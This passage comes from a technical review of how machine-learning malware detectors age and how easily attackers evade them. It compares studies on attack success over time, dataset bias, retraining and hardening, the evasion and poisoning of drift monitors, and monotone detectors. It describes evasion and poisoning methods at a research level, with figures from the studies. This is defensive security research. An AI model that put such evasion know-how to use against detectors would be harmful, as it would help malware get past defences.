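|---|---|---|---|---|---|
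| Emulator | Dynamic | 0.743 | 0.728 | 0.3 | 0.180 |
| Real phone | Dynamic | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.2 | 0.169 |
| Emulator | Static | 0.807 | 0.498 | 22.2 | 0.105 |
| Real phone | Static | 0.861 | 0.596 | 18.2 | 0.096 |

With dynamic features, the attack flipped only two or three of every thousand correct verdicts. Yet RobustDrop, the fall in accuracy under attack since the same-year test, was 0.180 on the emulator and 0.169 on the phone. Even if the attack caused the whole difference between the two accuracy columns, it would account for only 0.015 of the 0.180 and 0.009 of the 0.169, so nearly all of the loss is due to ageing.

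RobustDrop was also larger for dynamic features, where the attack almost never worked, than for static features, where it flipped about a fifth of correct verdicts. A large RobustDrop is therefore a poor sign that a detector is easy to evade. RobustDrop's correlation with the gap in years was 0.681 for dynamic features on the emulator, so a strong correlation can also arise almost entirely from ageing.

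Static features allow a better test because the attack had a real effect on them. Sabbah and colleagues measured whether that effect grew with an amplification factor:

amplification factor = attack success rate in the later year / attack success rate in the same-year test

A factor of 2 means the attack succeeded twice as often on the later apps, and a factor of 1 means no change. The median for static features was 1.015 on the emulator and 0.999 on the phone, so the attack was typically about as successful against an old detector as against a new one.

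The factor becomes unstable when the same-year success rate is close to zero. If an attack flips one verdict in a thousand at first and five in a thousand later, the factor is 5, although only four more verdicts in a thousand have changed. Sabbah and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but when the same-year rate is zero, the result depends on the size of that constant. They therefore interpret the factor only where the same-year rate is large enough to matter. The medians for dynamic features, 0.223 and 0.169, are very weak evidence that age made evasion harder, because the success rates were so low.

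Detectors can differ widely even when the median is near 1. Detectors trained earlier showed a weak tendency toward larger increases in success rate. The rank correlation between training year and the change in success rate was −0.246 on the emulator and −0.195 on the phone.

Sabbah and colleagues found that accuracy under attack fell more steeply than ordinary accuracy in several settings. This is better evidence of amplification than RobustDrop. If an attack always flips 20% of correct verdicts, a 10-point fall in ordinary accuracy produces only an 8-point fall under attack, so a steeper fall under attack means that the attack's success rate rose. Their results support the view that ageing makes evasion easier for some early detectors with static features, but not for the typical detector in the study.

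### Why the columns don't multiply

The attack's share of the loss can't be calculated directly from the table, because the entries don't multiply to give the reported accuracy under attack. For static features on the emulator, 0.807 × (1 − 0.222) is 0.628, but the table gives 0.498. Errors that the attack corrects can't explain the difference, because they would raise accuracy under attack above the product.

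The likely reason is that each entry summarises many detectors and pairs of years. Sabbah and colleagues use medians in much of their analysis, and the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three tests have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 without an attack, and attack success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%. The median accuracy is 0.8 and the median success rate is 20%, which gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. But the accuracies under attack are 0.45, 0.64 and 0.45, with a median of 0.45.

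The conclusion about dynamic features holds despite this problem because the attack had so little effect by every measure. For static features, we would need the separate results of each test to reliably divide the lost accuracy between drift and the attack.

### An attack that scored zero

The study's other attack, SPSA, had a success rate of zero on both devices and with both kinds of features. This result is weak evidence about the detectors, because forcing the altered lists back to valid values removed most of the attack's changes.

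If SPSA changes a permission from 0 to, say, 0.3, the value has to go back to 0. SPSA initially changed nine static features per app, and none of those changes remained. For dynamic features, the average number of changes fell from 4.78 to zero on the emulator and from 6.15 to 0.57 on the phone.

SPSA flipped no correct verdicts, so it can't have lowered accuracy, and any decline in the SPSA results must come from ageing. Sabbah and colleagues nevertheless write that SPSA's effect appears mainly as lower accuracy under attack.

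SPSA was effectively no attack, so it serves as an accidental control for RobustDrop. With static features, the rank correlation between training year and RobustDrop was −0.432 on the emulator and −0.426 on the phone under SPSA, compared with −0.461 and −0.415 under FGSM. The tendency for detectors trained on earlier years to lose more is therefore almost the same with or without a working attack.

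### When few detections remain

McFadden and colleagues report a much clearer rise in attack success, from 70.0% on malware from the training year to 95.4% on malware three years newer. Even so, the attack can account for only a small part of the oldest detectors' lost accuracy. Without any attack, detectors trained on 2021 data missed 35.6% of the malware from that year, which left 64 samples in every 100 for an attack to hide. They missed 95.0% of the malware from 2024, which left only 5 in every 100, so the attack could hide fewer additional samples even though its success rate was higher.

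The success rate could have risen only because there were fewer detections to divide by. McFadden and colleagues attacked only malware that all seven detectors had caught, which could favour samples that are easy to disguise.

Detecting less malware would not normally have that effect. If drift simply lowers every score, a detector first stops detecting the malware closest to its boundary, which is usually the easiest to disguise.

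In the same-year tests, there were about 43 resistant samples for every 100 that the attack hid. Three years later there were about 5. For selection alone to explain this rise in the attack's success rate, the proportion of resistant malware that the old detectors still caught would have had to shrink about nine times as much as the proportion of easily hidden malware.

That could happen if the mix of families changed, or if the old detector recognised newer malware by smaller margins than a new detector would. McFadden and colleagues' figures fit both explanations.

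The figures for newer malware also come from fewer samples. REPLICANT's success rate across all four age groups was 73.1%, but the plain average of the four rates is 83.4%. If the combined rate gives each sample equal weight, at least 64% of the attacked samples must have come from the training year. The five attacks that show the trend all used the same small set of newer malware, so their results aren't independent evidence of the trend.

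### Two datasets from the same years

How much of the lost accuracy is due to ageing and how much to the attack also depends on how fast detectors appear to age, which varies greatly between datasets. Kan and colleagues hoped that the TESSERACT rules on dates and malware shares would make results from different studies comparable. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT* on two well-known Android datasets that follow the rules, APIGraph and Transcendent. Both cover 2014 to 2018, and they are similar in size, with 241,611 and 259,230 apps respectively.

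They trained five detectors on one year's data and tested them on the next year's, repeating this for four pairs of consecutive years. The table gives the AUT of F1, averaged over the four pairs. MalScan uses the pattern of calls between an app's functions.

| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 |
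| HCC | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Every detector did much better on APIGraph than on Transcendent. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced the ones in the 2014 training data, but APIGraph showed no such clear trend. Whether someone concludes that detectors stay accurate for a year could therefore depend on which dataset they use.

Chow and colleagues looked for the causes in how researchers had assembled the data. The most striking cause was the source of the apps. Nearly all of APIGraph's goodware came from Google Play, but 82% of its malware came from VirusShare, a repository of malware samples. A detector can do well on such data by learning to tell where an app came from.

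To test this, they trained DREBIN on goodware from Google Play and malware from other app markets. Its F1 was 0.90 on new apps from the same sources. F1 fell to 0.08 when the malware came from Google Play and the goodware from elsewhere, and was 0.78 when all the apps came from Google Play. No time passed in these tests, so a change in sources alone can cause a drop in F1 that looks like severe ageing.

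The measured decline also depended on how the apps were dated. Chow and colleagues trained on Transcendent's 2016 apps and tested on those from 2017 and 2018. When they dated apps by the last change to the code file, all five detectors stayed fairly stable. When they used the date on which AndroZoo, a large research archive, had collected each app, all five declined more during 2017 and early 2018. They therefore recommend dating apps by publication.

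The choice of years also changed which detector scored higher. On Transcendent, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.79 when trained on 2016 data and tested on 2017 data, compared with 0.52 for DeepDrebin. A year later, DREBIN scored 0.64 and DeepDrebin 0.82. Researchers who test only one of these periods could mistake an unusual year for an effect of age.

Two other differences had less direct effects. APIGraph counts an app as malware if 15 antivirus engines flag it, while Transcendent requires only four. The stricter threshold hardly changed the mix of families, but it changed which markets the malware came from and excluded most of the malware in AndroZoo. Chow and colleagues also calculated that a dataset needs about 650 malware samples per month to represent the whole archive, but APIGraph averaged 373 and Transcendent 439.

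### What Hypercube corrects

Chow and colleagues built Hypercube to avoid these problems by drawing on a single market and using publication dates. They used a statistical formula to set the number of apps per month. The first version contained 159,839 apps from 2021 to 2023 and was smaller than the one McFadden and colleagues used. In it, an app counted as malware if four engines flagged it.

Detectors did worse on Hypercube than on either older dataset. DREBIN's AUT was 0.57 when it was trained on 2021 data and tested on 2022 data, and 0.49 a year later. Scores still depended on the year, with DeepDrebin's falling from 0.58 to 0.36 and MalScan's rising from 0.49 to 0.65. A dataset from one market also isn't enough to tell how detectors age in others, because apps differ a lot between markets. When Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on Google Play apps and tested it on apps from other markets,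 its F1 was only 0.27.

Bias from data sources is a greater risk in the thirteen-year study, because *KronoDroid* takes its malware and goodware from different collections and the detectors may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. This could affect how the detectors age and how easily an attack changes their classifications, but nobody has measured either effect.

*The Illusion of Success* (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026) suggests that the problem goes beyond these datasets. It tested six leading detectors on 115,558 Android apps from 2011 to 2023, training on two years and testing on the next two. The study removed duplicates and took both malicious and benign apps from Google Play, but F1 still ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period. The detectors tended to do well or badly in the same periods even though they used very different features, so the data seems to have mattered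 more than the detectors' design.

Tegegn and Rubin also built a deliberately naive detector that used only package names, the identifiers that developers choose for their apps. It did about as well as the leading detectors, and sometimes better. A high score on new apps can therefore come from patterns that have little to do with what malware does. If such a pattern disappears a few years later, the lost accuracy counts as ageing in the formula above, even though the detector never had a sound way to recognise the malware.

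### Measurements that would separate the causes

The most useful step would be to test old and new detectors on the same malware. For example, researchers could train one detector on 2021 apps and another on 2022 apps, then attack only the 2023 malware that both catch. The families, labels and available changes would be identical, so a different mix of malware could not explain a higher success rate against the 2021 detector. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several pairs of years, because one year's apps might be better training data than another's regardless of age.

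Researchers would also need to record the verdict on each sample with and without the attack. For malware, this gives four counts: samples caught both times, only without the attack, only with it, and neither time. In the third group, the attack backfired. Separate counts for malware, goodware and each large family would show whether a change in the mix of samples had produced the trend.

Margins for each year would show whether the detected malware had moved closer to the boundary. They are easiest to interpret when the detectors have the same false-alarm rate, since a stricter threshold also reduces margins. Li and colleagues come close to this kind of reporting for Windows malware, measuring detection without an attack and attack success separately, in five monthly periods and at three false-alarm rates. But they updated their detector every month, so their results don't show what happens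 to a detector that isn't updated.

They also used two attacks of very different strength, which is useful because an effect of age can be missed with only one. Their full-knowledge attack always succeeded against the undefended detector, so only the much weaker black-box attack could have shown an increase in success rate with age.

Measuring detection at several edit budgets would test more exactly whether drift has lowered every score equally. Before drift, the detector in the ten-sample example catches all ten samples when they are unchanged, eight after two changes to each and five after five changes. Suppose the aged detector catches eight without an attack. If drift has lowered every score equally, it has had the same effect as two changes, so the aged detector should catch five after three more. If it catches only three samples, either some scores have fallen further than others or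 each change now has a larger effect.

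## Whether updating a detector restores its resistance

Most of the detectors described so far never changed after their release. In practice, developers update detectors, usually through active learning. Every month or so, a selection procedure picks a small number of recent programs, experts label them, and the developers retrain the detector with them added. *Trident* calls active learning the predominant technique against drift, and says it is costly because experts must label the samples.

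Retraining doesn't always help much, even when nobody is attacking. Abusnaina, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Limitations of Machine Learning for Malware Detection Under Concept Drift*, found that it improved malware detection only marginally and worsened goodware detection. Even where retraining restores accuracy, it may not restore resistance to evasion. If old detectors are easier to evade because newer malware lies closer to their decision boundary, training on newer malware should widen the margins and make evasion harder again. But if ageing and evasion are separate weaknesses, an update could fix one without changing the other.

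### Retraining on past years

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* compared detectors trained on a single year with detectors retrained on all apps up to a given year. Sabbah and colleagues also ran two controls. One used a sample of past apps, meant to match the size of a single year's training set, to check whether any benefit came only from having more data. The other used only the latest three years, to check whether old apps were making the detector worse. None of the detectors were trained on altered apps.

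These are the results for static features under FGSM, the study's main attack:

| Training data | Emulator: accuracy | Emulator: accuracy under attack | Emulator: attack success (%) | Phone: accuracy | Phone: accuracy under attack | Phone: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.807 | 0.498 | 22.2 | 0.861 | 0.596 | 18.2 |
| All past years | 0.827 | 0.563 | 25.6 | 0.874 | 0.615 | 23.6 |
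| Sample of all past years | 0.805 | 0.539 | 28.8 | 0.865 | 0.642 | 18.8 |
| Latest three years | 0.807 | 0.508 | 29.8 | 0.860 | 0.530 | 27.8 |

Training on all past years raised accuracy under attack on both devices. However, in the summary figures from Sabbah and colleagues, the attack success rate was also higher than with single-year training in all twelve comparisons, counting both devices, both kinds of feature and the two controls. They nevertheless write that retraining reduces attack success.

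As elsewhere in this study, each entry seems to summarise many detectors and years, so the columns needn't agree with one another.

The amount of data doesn't explain the gains in accuracy under attack. On the phone, training on the small sample gave higher accuracy (0.642) than training on the full set (0.615), which had nearly seven times as many apps. On the emulator, the full set did slightly better. A wider spread of years may have mattered more than the amount of data. Detectors trained only on the latest three years had the highest attack success rate on both devices.

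With dynamic features, retraining on all past years lowered accuracy. Without an attack, it fell from 0.743 to 0.605 on the emulator and from 0.782 to 0.693 on the phone. Under attack, it fell by similar amounts, from 0.728 to 0.572 on the emulator and from 0.773 to 0.666 on the phone. Sabbah and colleagues suggest that old samples can keep a detector from adapting fully to recent apps. That can't be the whole explanation, because retraining on just the latest three years brought accuracy back only to 0.634 on the emulator and left it at 0.688 on the phone.

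The attack may also have become stronger. For each detector, Sabbah and colleagues trained the attacker's surrogate on the detector's own training data, so retraining the detector also gave the attacker a surrogate trained on many more examples. A better surrogate usually makes a better attack, so some of the rise in attack success could come from the improved surrogate rather than from the detector becoming easier to evade.

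### Whether the comparison covers the same years

The rows of the table are comparable only if each covers the same pairs of training year and test year. Suppose a detector's accuracy under attack is 0.7 on apps one year newer than its training data and 0.5 on apps five years newer. A row with more five-year gaps will look worse than a row with more one-year gaps, even if retraining made no difference.

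Sabbah and colleagues don't state that the rows cover the same pairs, and the sizes of the training sets suggest that some don't. On the phone, the sample of past apps averages 3,747 apps, the same as the single-year sets it was supposed to match. On the emulator, the sample averages 3,668 apps and the single-year sets average 2,220. The emulator averages should also match if the two rows covered the same training years.

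According to the paper's description of its graphs, retrained detectors had consistently higher median accuracy on future years than single-year detectors, but the summary numbers for dynamic features show the opposite. Both could be true if the summary rows cover different sets of years.

RobustDrop, the fall in accuracy under attack since the same-year test, makes retraining look more successful than it was, because a detector can also get a smaller drop by starting with lower accuracy. For static features, retraining on all past years cut RobustDrop from 0.105 to 0.036 on the emulator and from 0.096 to 0.014 on the phone. Adding each drop back to the accuracy under attack gives a rough same-year score. On the phone, this score is 0.692 for the single-year detectors and 0.629 for the retrained ones, so about three quarters of the apparent improvement comes from a lower starting point. On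 the emulator, the scores are almost equal, at 0.603 and 0.599, so the improvement looks more genuine.

The problem is clearest for the phone detectors trained on the latest three years. They were less accurate under attack than the single-year detectors (0.530 versus 0.596), yet their RobustDrop was smaller (0.068 versus 0.096).

Because there are so many doubts about the comparison, the study is only weak evidence that retraining restores some of a static-feature detector's accuracy under attack. It provides no good evidence that retraining makes the attack itself less likely to succeed.

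### Five ways to maintain a detector

McFadden and colleagues ran a clearer experiment on Android apps from 2022 to 2024. They maintained their seven kinds of detector in five ways:

- With no update, the detector stayed as it was.
- With active learning, each month they selected 400 new apps, those about which the detector was least certain, and retrained it with their correct labels. The dataset has roughly 4,700 apps per month, so this is about one in twelve.
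- With adversarial training alone, they hardened the detector on altered malware at the start and never updated it.
- With adversarial training followed by active learning, they hardened the detector at the start and then gave it ordinary monthly updates.
- With robust active learning, their own proposal, each month they also attacked the malware collected in that period and added the altered versions to the update, labelled as malware.

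The table gives averages over the whole test period.

| Maintenance | F1 without attack (%) | Attack success, full knowledge (%) | Attack success, verdicts only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

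Active learning nearly doubled the detectors' average F1, though the score remained below the 80.4 they had averaged in their first month. It improved resistance much less, and attackers still evaded almost every detection.

This result supports the view that ageing and evasion are separate weaknesses, but the attack was so strong against unhardened detectors that even a sizeable increase in their margins might not have stopped it. The attacker who saw only verdicts was a little less certain to succeed, and its success rate did fall by about five percentage points.

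The fourth row matters most to a developer who already uses adversarial training. Ordinary updates raised these detectors' F1 from 29.5 to 47.9, but the attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. If a developer hardened and tested a detector at release and then updated it this way every month, it would become more accurate but much less resistant, and the release test would overstate its resistance.

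Robust active learning avoided most of this loss, but its F1 was 0.8 points lower than that of ordinary active learning. It also takes more computing, because the developers have to train and run an attack for every update. Each monthly update needs only one round of attack and retraining, however, compared with fifteen for the initial hardening.

### Why ordinary updates undo hardening

McFadden and colleagues point out that ordinary active learning never trains the detector on altered malware. Retraining favors changes that reduce errors on the training set. If the new samples include no attacks, a change that helps the detector classify ordinary apps but lets altered malware through does not increase the training error.

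For example, suppose that among the apps labelled this month, 60 benign apps and 5 malicious ones contain a certain harmless string. Treating the string as a sign of goodware reduces the detector's errors on these apps, so training shifts the string's weight toward benign, and malware that contains it gets a lower score. If the update also includes 100 altered malware samples with the string, it appears in 105 malicious apps and 60 benign ones, and training no longer shifts the weight that way. The initial hardening included altered samples like these, but ordinary updates don't, so the weight can gradually return to where it was before hardening.

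The choice of samples for an update may add to the problem. The apps a detector is least certain about lie close to its boundary, so updating on them changes the boundary mainly where altered malware has to cross it.

A similar effect occurs in image recognition. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) studied networks that were trained to resist one attack and later another. They could lose resistance to the earlier attack, which the paper compares to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it learns a new one. Some methods of further training gave about as much resistance to both attacks as training from scratch, so the loss isn't inevitable. The comparison with malware detectors is loose, because the image networks were trained against a new attack, whereas an ordinary detector update includes no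 attack.

Updates are less likely to weaken resistance that comes from a detector's structure. Herzog and colleagues built a detector of this kind and report that attackers never evaded it in 30 months of testing with updates.

### Attackers who didn't adapt

The attackers in the five-way comparison learned their strategy during the detectors' training period and kept it for the rest of the test, while the detectors changed every month.

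This makes the loss of resistance under ordinary updates more convincing. A strategy that had almost stopped working began to work again, although the attacker had learned nothing new. The 19.4% success rate is an average over the whole test, so if the rate rose steadily from near zero, it would have been close to 40% by the end.

For robust active learning, the fixed attackers are a serious limitation. They succeeded only 0.1% of the time against hardened detectors. In a separate test of the hardened detectors, before any updates, McFadden and colleagues found average success rates of 9.9% for REPLICANT and 16.3% for APG. APG succeeded 51.2% of the time against HCC, one of the neural networks. The tests differ in other ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is that a fixed attacker can't search for the weaknesses that remain after hardening.

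The 0.6% for robust active learning therefore shows that the updated detectors could still recognise an old strategy. An attacker who retrained each month would probably do better, but the experiment doesn't show by how much. The attackers' knowledge also seems to have gone out of date, since against hardened detectors with ordinary updates, the attacker with full knowledge did no better than the one that received only verdicts.

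With active learning alone, attack success fell slightly, from 99.9% to 98.2% for one attacker and from 93.9% to 88.5% for the other. Again, this could mean that updating made the detectors slightly more resistant, or only that the attackers' strategies suited the original detectors better than the updated ones.

All the attackers also used the same collection of code fragments throughout. The experiment on capability drift showed that hardening protects poorly against fragments missing from training, so a developer would have to keep both the collection and the training malware up to date. McFadden and colleagues tested one dataset and one kind of change to an app, so robust active learning might do better or worse on other datasets or against other changes.

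### Training old and new malware to look alike

Li and colleagues studied a different way of updating. Their Windows detector, AdvDA, learns from 500 newly labelled files a month, alongside about 3,000 older malware samples and a larger number of older benign files. Training only on the recent files would teach the detector little because there are so few of them, but training mostly on the old files could leave it out of date.

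AdvDA tries to make the old files more useful by changing how its network represents them. The network converts each file into a list of 512 numbers, and a classifier uses the list to decide whether the file is malware. A further network, the discriminator, uses the same list to guess whether the file is old or new. If the discriminator guesses well, old and new files still look different to the detector. Training therefore tries to minimise

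errors on old files + λ₁ × errors on new files + λ₂ × difference between old and new

where the last term is large when the discriminator succeeds. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each part, and Li and colleagues use 0.5 and 0.02. If the old and new files come to have similar representations, a boundary learned mostly from the old ones should also work for the new ones.

Resistance might carry over in the same way. Developers have far more labeled samples of old malware than of new malware, so it would help if hardening a detector on old files also made it resist attacks that use new ones.

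To test whether updating a detector restores its resistance, Li and colleagues used old files from March to May 2024 and updated the detector each month from July to November. They tested each version on the following month's malware. Between 27% and 50% of the families in each month had not appeared in the month before, so the detector faced considerable drift. However, the benign files had no dates, and the experiment treats benign software as unchanging.

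The white-box attacker could slightly alter every part of the image that the detector makes from a file. The black-box attacker saw only the detector's score and had to alter real programs. Against AdvDA without any hardening, the white-box attacker succeeded 100% of the time and the black-box attacker 12.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained the updated detector further on altered files. They altered the new files in every version but handled the old ones in several ways, including leaving them unaltered. They attacked each version afresh, so these results don't depend on an outdated attack strategy.

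Against small changes to the image, the best detector trained on changes of that size, with both old and new files altered, cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3.2%. When the old files were left unaltered, the rate was 28.6%. In this case, resistance learned from old malware carried over to new malware.

Against changed programs, altering only the new files cut the success rate from 12.9% to 5.1%. Altering the old files as well lowered it only slightly more, to 3.2%. Li and colleagues think the second drop was small because the program changes that work depend on the particular file, so the detector learns little about new malware from examples made from old malware.

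### The cost in detection

The next table shows the drawbacks of these versions. "Large" changes to the image are four times the size of the small ones. All percentages are averages over five months and three false-alarm rates, from 0.5% to 2%.

| Version of AdvDA | Success of large image changes (%) | Success of program changes (%) | Malware caught without attack (%) | Time per update (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
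| Not hardened | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| Hardened against small image changes | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| Hardened against large image changes | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| Hardened against program changes, new files only | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| Hardened against program changes, old and new files | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

Hardening against large image changes lowered ordinary detection by nearly 13 percentage points. The less demanding defence against changed programs barely affected ordinary detection, and an update with it took about 45 minutes. The more thorough defence took 77 times as long as an update without hardening and cut the share of malware that the detector caught by more than half.

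Program changes succeed least often against this last version, but it still catches less malware under that attack than the detector without hardening. It catches at most 31.3% of malware, before anyone alters a file. The detector without hardening catches 70.3%, so an attacker would have to hide more than 55% of those detections to bring it down to the same level. The black-box attacker in the experiment hid 12.9%.

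That comparison assumes that the attack works about equally well on all detected malware, and the true success rate may be higher. To compare the versions fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors caught. The weakest detector largely determined which samples qualified, so they were mostly those that the other detectors recognised with the most confidence. Some months also had few qualifying samples, with only 54 from September at the strictest false-alarm rate. Even so, the success rate on the remaining malware would have to be several times higher to make up a difference of 39 percentage points.

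The gain from the less demanding defence is also less certain than the averages suggest. Attack success against the unhardened detector averaged 12.9% but varied widely between months, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. With the defence, it averaged 5.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

### Resistance to one attack but not another

Hardening a detector against one attack gave it almost no protection against the other. Both versions hardened against program changes failed every time against image changes, as the original detector did. For the six versions hardened against image changes, program changes succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 12.9% for the original detector given how much the monthly results varied.

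The resistance fails to transfer because small changes spread across an entire image have little in common with a few local changes to a program. A detector that has learned to ignore one kind can still react to the other. A developer who includes attacks in an update therefore still has to guess which attacks will come. Hardening against the program attack at least protects against something an attacker could actually build.

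Li and colleagues suggest running separately hardened detectors side by side and flagging any file that at least one of them classifies as malicious. An attacker would then have to evade all of them. Li and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and the detectors' false alarms would add up to some extent.

Their study doesn't measure whether resistance wears off between updates, because they hardened AdvDA again every month. But like the work on robust active learning, it found that developers can include altered malware in regular updates without losing much ordinary detection, provided that they choose the altered samples well.

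### Choosing samples for labelling under attack

Active learning also depends on choosing the right samples. McFadden and colleagues chose the samples the detector was least certain about, but some systems use a separate drift monitor, a model that estimates how much each new program differs from the training data. Experts examine the programs with the highest estimated difference and may recognise malware that the detector missed, which can then be added to the training data for the next update.

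Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested such systems, with detector and monitor together, on Android apps and Windows files. In most of their experiments, an analyst could inspect the 500 most unfamiliar samples each month, which was 12% of the Android apps and 8% of the Windows files. An attack counted as a success only if the detector classified the malware as benign and the monitor did not select it for the analyst.

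They used two monitors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE compares a program with a typical training example of each class and treats the program as unfamiliar if it is far from both. Transcendent (not the Android dataset of the same name) estimates how well a program fits its assigned class, partly from the program's distance to a decision boundary.

Larger changes generally fooled the detector more often, but they could also make the malware look more unfamiliar to CADE. As a result, the success rate against both together sometimes fell as the changes grew.

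Attacks got past the detector and the monitor Transcendent together much more often when Yang and colleagues built Transcendent on the ordinary detector's own network than when they built it on a network trained to keep malware and goodware far apart. A monitor built on the detector's network represents programs in much the same way as the detector, so if altered malware lies well inside the benign region, both can treat it as an ordinary benign program.

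Yang and colleagues also examined poisoning, in which an attacker adds altered but correctly labelled benign programs to the retraining data. More poisoned samples could lower the combined success rate, again because of how the monitor represented unfamiliar programs. The attacks changed lists of features. The main results come from malware in the original training set, although the researchers report similar results for later samples. The experiments show how detectors and monitors can interact, but not how often attackers would evade both in practice.

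Monitors that track a detector's scores as a whole have a related weakness. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found that attacks that had to stay close to ordinary malware showed up less in these monitors, while larger changes increased both evasion and visible drift.

Altered malware that both the detector and the monitor miss is unlikely to reach an expert, so the next update won't train the detector to catch it. If it enters the training data labeled as benign, the update could even train the detector to accept similar malware. Robust active learning depends less on the monitor for altered samples, because developers make these themselves from malware they have already identified. They still need the monitor to find new families, which they can't produce by altering known malware.

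## Whether resistance can be built in so that it lasts

Adversarial training protects a detector against the attacks used in training, but McFadden and colleagues found that much of this protection disappears when attackers get new code fragments or developers run ordinary updates. Developers can instead choose a monotone detector, whose malware score can never fall when somebody adds something to a program. Attackers therefore can't evade it by adding features, whatever data it learns from.

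### Why additions can't lower the score

Write x ≤ x′ if a program with features x′ has every feature in x and possibly more. A detector f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Suppose the detector flags a malicious program, so f(x) is above the threshold t. If the attacker adds any set A of features, then x ≤ x with A, and therefore

f(x with A) ≥ f(x) > t

The detector still flags the program whatever the size of A, so the result holds for any edit budget. It also holds for an attacker who knows everything about the detector.

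The guarantee doesn't weaken over time, because it comes from the detector's form, not its training data. A monotone detector trained in 2013 would resist additions to malware written in 2026 as completely as additions to malware from 2013, provided it flagged the malware to begin with. The guarantee also holds after retraining, as long as developers keep the constraint. But an update can lower a feature's weight, so the new version may miss malware that the old one caught.

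A linear detector is monotone if it has no negative weights. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used the same restriction to make neural networks harder to evade. The drawback is that the detector ignores evidence that an app is benign, even when that evidence is genuine. For example, a benign app might contain two suspicious strings with weights of 0.9 and 0.6 and a harmless one with a weight of −2.0. An ordinary detector scores it −0.5 and lets it through. Without the negative weight, the score is 1.5. The developer has to raise the threshold to avoid a false alarm, and the detector then misses any malware that scores below the new threshold.

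### What the guarantee costs

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) measured this cost in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, using 1.1 million Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. They compared an ordinary detector made of decision trees with a monotone one. For the monotone detector, they also dropped features that an attacker could easily switch both on and off, which left about half of the original 200,000 features.

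At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware and the monotone one 61.9%, averaged over five training dates. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. They didn't test the monotone constraint separately, so some of the difference may come from the discarded features.

A monotone detector can still use evidence that a file is benign if attackers can't fake that evidence. Incer and colleagues included digital signatures from trusted companies by setting the feature to 1 when the signature is missing, so removing a signature raises the score. They assumed that malware authors could not obtain such a signature.

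Such assumptions can become outdated while the proof remains valid. Microsoft, which added monotone models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018, described attackers who had fraudulently obtained trusted certificates for their malware, often by posing as legitimate businesses. Its monotone models therefore ignore certificates. Incer and colleagues had limited the risk by accepting only well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in their data, but their guarantee would still fail if an attacker obtained one of those signatures.

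Detection also declines over time. These are the results for detectors trained on scans from before 22 March 2013 and never updated:

| Test data starting in | Monotone: malware caught (%) | Monotone: false alarms (%) | Ordinary: malware caught (%) | Ordinary: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 57.1 | 1.0 | 68.1 | 0.9 |
| July 2013 | 61.3 | 2.0 | 71.1 | 1.7 |
| November 2013 | 54.5 | 4.6 | 67.5 | 5.7 |
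| February 2014 | 49.4 | 9.1 | 58.0 | 9.6 |
| June 2014 | 44.3 | 4.6 | 46.6 | 3.8 |

The monotone detector lost less than the ordinary one here, but that wasn't always the case. Among detectors trained on scans from before mid-November 2013, both kinds had lost about 26 percentage points by June 2014. Monotone detectors don't lose their resistance to additions, but they catch less and less malware unless developers update them.

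Developers can recover much of the lost detection by running a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one and flagging a program if either does. One such combination, built by Incer and colleagues, caught 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. Additions can't hide the 56% that the monotone detector catches, but they might hide the other 17%. Microsoft also runs monotone models alongside ordinary ones. The monotone models catch less malware overall, but the company reported that one of them protected about 200,000 devices a month from malware that its other models missed.

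### The features have to be monotone too

The proof assumes that adding something to a program never lowers the value of a feature. DREBIN's strings satisfy this assumption, because additions leave the existing strings in place. But some Windows detectors use proportions, such as the share of a file taken up by each byte value, and adding data lowers some of these.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* shows that the monotonicity constraint alone gave no protection when the feature set included such proportions. In tests with eight attacks, a monotone network resisted every attack on 71.5% of the malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

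The paper also proves that any detector that resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotone detector with suitable features. This result has limited practical use because the proof in effect uses the detector's own score as the new feature, which doesn't give developers a way to find good features.

The paper's system, ERDALT, uses examples of attacks to try to learn combinations of features that an attacker can't lower. If an attacker can replace one function with an equivalent one, for example, the count of the original function may fall, but the combined count of the two won't. ERDALT passes these combinations to a monotone network. For 96.0% of samples, it resisted every attack, and it also ranked malware above goodware slightly more reliably than the ordinary network.

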